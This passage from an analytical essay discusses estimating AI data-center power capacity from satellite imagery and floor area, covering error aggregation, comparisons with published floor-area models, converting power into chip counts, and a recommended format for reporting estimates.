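Adding up the estimates for many sites removes much of the error, but not the part that all the sites share. If Epoch AI's 96 sites were equal in size and their errors independent, an error of a factor of 1.4 at each site would shrink to a factor of about 1.035 in their 15.1 GW total.

Errors that affect every site in the same way remain. If the regression assigns chillers 10% too much capacity, every site with chillers is too high and adding more sites doesn't help. The cooling overhead and the default values of peak PUE can cause the same problem. The formula used earlier for averaging several estimates also gives the error of a total:

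| Share of the error variance common to all sites | Factor for the total | 80% range for 15.1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.035 | 14.6–15.6 GW |
| 10% | 1.12 | 13.5–16.9 GW |
| 50% | 1.27 | 11.9–19.2 GW |
| All | 1.40 | 10.8–21.1 GW |

The true share is unknown but probably well below 100%, because Epoch AI uses chip counts or company figures at some sites. However, the largest sites make up much of the total, so errors at individual sites cancel out less than they would across 96 equal sites.

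Estimates of facility power also share an error from the assumed peak PUE. Epoch AI puts facility power 20 to 50% above IT power, which would be 18.1 to 22.7 GW for the 96 sites. If the assumed peak PUE were 0.1 too low at every site, the total would be about 1.5 GW too low.

Sites missing from Epoch AI's database add more uncertainty to a worldwide total than any of the errors above. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. If the missing sites need as much power per unit of computing as the covered sites, the 15.1 GW at the covered sites implies about 33 GW worldwide, with a range of 19 to 50 GW.

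Growth rates are less sensitive to shared errors. If every estimate is 20% too high in both years, the ratio between the years is still correct. The ratio can be wrong if the equipment changes. If a model is 10% too low for chillers and 10% too high for dry coolers, a complete switch from chillers to dry coolers would look like 22% growth, even with no change in capacity.

### Estimating capacity from floor area

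A simpler method is to measure the building and ignore its equipment. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2024) made the largest published attempt at this for American data centers, in *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era*. They collected data on 2,132 sites, including capacities for 1,795, mostly from the data center information company Baxtel. They trained a model on those 1,795 sites to estimate the capacities of the other 337.

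The model builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Its inputs were floor area, climate, grid region and whether the site was a hyperscale data center. Floor area was by far the most important. Where Baxtel and other listings didn't give floor area, Guidi and colleagues used building outlines from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. An outline shows how much ground a building covers, so a two-story hall can have twice the floor area its outline suggests.

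The model had an R-squared of 0.77, meaning that it explained 77% of the variation in capacity between sites. This is weak evidence of its accuracy at large sites, because the data centers ranged from 0.04 to 325 MW, with a median of 4.5 MW, and a model can explain much of that variation just by distinguishing small buildings from large ones. The model also tended to underestimate capacity.

A later study is limited to hyperscale data centers. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, cover 403 sites with an average facility power of 39.9 MW. Only six lacked a capacity figure. The researchers tested the model by hiding some of the known capacities and predicting them, and they chose the hidden sites in several ways:

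| Hidden sites | R-squared | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random 15% of sites | 0.807 | 8.1 MW | 12.5 MW |
| Random 15% of sites, repeated | 0.491 | 10.4 MW | 20.0 MW |
| Whole grid regions | 0.667 | 12.3 MW | 18.0 MW |
| Whole states | 0.609 | 11.8 MW | 18.4 MW |
| Whole climate categories | 0.279 | 13.5 MW | 27.2 MW |

The root-mean-square error gives more weight to large misses. R-squared also depends on how much the hidden sites differ from each other. This is one reason it can be higher for whole regions than for random sites even though the average error is larger. Guidi and colleagues consider the climate test the right guide for sites in places the data doesn't cover. In that test, the average error is about a third of the average site's capacity.

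The first two results are also a reason for caution about Epoch AI's accuracy figures. A single lucky choice of test sites raised R-squared from 0.491 to 0.807, even though the model had not seen any of those sites during training.

The spread of power density allows a rough comparison, although R-squared can't be converted into an error factor like 1.4. The median hyperscale site in the 2026 study has 1.56 kW of facility power per square meter, and the middle half of the sites have 1.11 to 2.14 kW. Multiplying each building's floor area by the median would therefore give estimates within a factor of about 1.4 for only half of the sites. On the bell-curve assumption, 80% of the estimates would be within a factor of about 1.9. The full model also uses climate and region, so it may be somewhat more accurate.

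By this comparison, counting cooling equipment is clearly more accurate than measuring floor area, if Epoch AI's 80% figure is right. But the two sets of sites are different, and the "known" capacities in the floor-area studies are reported figures that nobody measured independently.

The error is larger for AI sites because new AI halls have much more power capacity per square meter. At 1.56 kW per square meter, the three main Fairwater buildings would have a capacity of about 174 MW, but current estimates put it at roughly 450 MW. Guidi and colleagues warn that AI facilities can be much more power-dense than older cloud facilities, and present their model only as a way to fill a few gaps in their data.

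Floor area is still useful for buildings with no visible cooling equipment, such as standard AWS data centers, and for catching errors of a factor of two or more. Measuring it also takes little effort, even for thousands of sites.

The 2026 study multiplies every site's capacity by the same load factor to estimate yearly electricity use, so an error in that factor affects every site. Varying the factor from 0.48 to 0.70 changes the total from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours, while leaving out the six estimated sites changes it by only about 1%. The 2024 study assumed a factor of 0.75 for all its sites and got about 193 terawatt-hours. With the 2026 study's central value of 0.58, the same capacities would have given 149.

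### Heim and Pilz's doubts

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Heim and Pilz had doubts about inferring chips and power consumption from satellite images, so they concluded that such images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power.

In its 2026 reply, the Federation defends using images to check construction progress independently, as well as to estimate capacity roughly. Its best example of checking progress is the Ajman data center. The developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations. The steel did not appear nearly complete until around August, although the Federation allows that Khazna may define "steel structures" differently. Khazna had promised in October 2024 that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of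 the first phase to December 2026.

This is good evidence that images can expose an optimistic announcement, but Heim and Pilz's doubts, as the Federation describes them, were about chips and power. The evidence answers some of those doubts better than others:

| What Heim and Pilz considered hard to determine | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Power consumption, if this means capacity | Mostly answered: a factor of about 1.4 where the equipment is outdoors and the analyst identifies it correctly |
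| Power consumption, if this means actual use | Not answered |
| Number of chips | Partly answered, but only if the analyst knows the type of chip from another source |
| Type of chips | Not answered by images |

To estimate the number of chips, an analyst divides IT power by the power per chip. A site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 71,000 H100s or 48,000 of the newer chips in GB200 racks. If the IT power estimate could also be off by a factor of 1.37 in either direction, the site could have anywhere from 35,000 to 98,000 chips.

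Epoch AI usually infers a site's chip type from estimates of which chips each company owns, assuming that chips enter service one quarter after their sale. For this step, it uses satellite images only to date the site's opening. For a Google site that begins operating in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's AI chips, TPU v6e and TPU v7.

The type of chip matters even more for computing power than for the number of chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's performance. Its current figures for Google Omaha work out to about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and its projection for late 2028 works out to about 2,290. An analyst who knew the site's IT power exactly but not its chips could still be wrong about its computing power by a factor of nearly three.

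The Federation suggests that an analyst could estimate the number of rows of racks from images taken before the roof goes on, when the foundations may show where the racks will stand. It doesn't report a test of this method.

### How to report an estimate

A useful estimate gives five pieces of information:

- **Quantity:** IT power or facility power, and whether it refers to one building or the whole site.
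- **Date:** the date of the image, which can be months before the date of publication.
- **Equipment:** the type and number of units, the number of fans on each, and how many units seem to be in service.
- **Assumptions:** capacity per unit and its design point, spares, cooling overhead and peak PUE.
- **Range:** the limits, the probability that the true value is between them, and any alternative that would put it far outside.

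For an invented building, a complete statement could read as follows:

On March 14, 2026, the building had about 40 MW of IT power, with an 80% range of 29 to 55 MW. The image shows 24 air-cooled chillers with 18 fans each, all apparently in service. The estimate assumes 2.0 MW per chiller at 35 °C, two spares and a cooling load 1.1 times the IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, facility power is about 56 MW. If the units are dry coolers, IT power is probably less than 20 MW.

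An estimate should be rounded to suit its margin of error. Epoch AI lists 237 MW of IT power for Google Omaha, and an error of up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the true value between 169 and 332 MW. "About 240 MW" would be just as informative, although the unrounded figure is useful in a spreadsheet for tracing the calculation.

The count and the assumptions are worth publishing even when the estimate is uncertain, because others can then correct the estimate. If a permit later shows that the invented building's chillers are rated at 1.65 MW each, anyone can recalculate its IT power as 22 × 1.65 / 1.1 = 33 MW without buying another image.
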